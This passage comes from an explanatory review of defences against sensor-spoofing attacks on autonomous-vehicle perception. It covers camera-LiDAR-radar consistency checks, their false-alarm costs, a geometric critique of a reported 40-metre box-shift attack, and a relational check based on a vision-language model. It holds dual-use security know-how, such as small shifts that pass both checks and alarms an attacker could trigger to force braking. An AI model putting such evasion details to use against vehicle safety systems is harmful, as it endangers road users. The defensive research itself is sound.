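
The LiDAR mattered little here because it supplied only relative speed, which the network can also infer from how fast a box grows. The car's own speed gave the network new information. An attacker would find it very difficult to control all three inputs at once, because that would take three separate, coordinated attacks.

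A second sensor also adds its own errors. When Yu and colleagues used LiDAR boxes in PhySense instead of boxes estimated from the camera, accuracy fell to 85.6%, because the LiDAR detector sometimes missed objects that nobody had attacked. The software must also match each camera detection to the right measurement from the other sensor. Reifschneider assumed perfect matching and used the vessels' own position reports in place of radar, so real false-alarm rates could be higher. Designers also have to decide what happens after an alarm. Man and colleagues recommend passing the warning to the planner rather than ignoring the object, since the object may be real. But if the planner brakes in response, an attacker could make the vehicle brake just by triggering the check.

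Data from two sensors can also be consistent with a false position. A camera measures direction well but distance badly, so an attacker who falsifies LiDAR data can move an object along the camera's line of sight. In *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) report that such an attack moved three-dimensional boxes by more than 40 metres while their outlines in the camera image kept an IoU above 0.9 with the camera's own boxes.

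That figure is hard to reconcile with a box of constant size. If an object moves from distance $d$ to $d'$, its outline shrinks by $d/d'$ in both directions, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\left(\frac{d}{d'}\right)^2$$

An IoU of 0.9 allows $d'$ to be only 5.4% larger than $d$, or 2.2 metres for a car 40 metres away. To shift a car from 20 metres to 60 and still fill the same outline, an attacker would presumably have to enlarge the false box as well. A car 1.8 metres wide would have to become 5.4 metres wide, which a size check like the one in PhySense should detect. A shift of 2 metres for a car 40 metres away would pass both tests and could still change how hard the vehicle using the detector brakes.

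Hallyburton and Pajic propose checking whether camera and LiDAR data agree on the spatial relationships between objects. A vision-language model describes the camera image in statements such as "the van is in front of the truck", and simple geometric rules produce similar statements from the LiDAR boxes. In their main example, a simulated scene with four objects, the attack moved the van far enough to change its relationship to the truck, and the two descriptions no longer matched. They present this as a feasibility study and give no detection or false-alarm rates. The method seems best suited to large shifts, because a parked car whose box moves one metre towards the lane is still beside the same van and behind the same truck.

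Motion measured by radar or LiDAR does not help distinguish one traffic sign from another, because signs stand still. Shape can help, since an octagon is unlikely to be a speed limit sign, but a 40 sign misread as 60 has the shape, size and roadside position expected of a 60 sign. To catch that error, a car needs a separate source for the speed limit, such as an up-to-date map.
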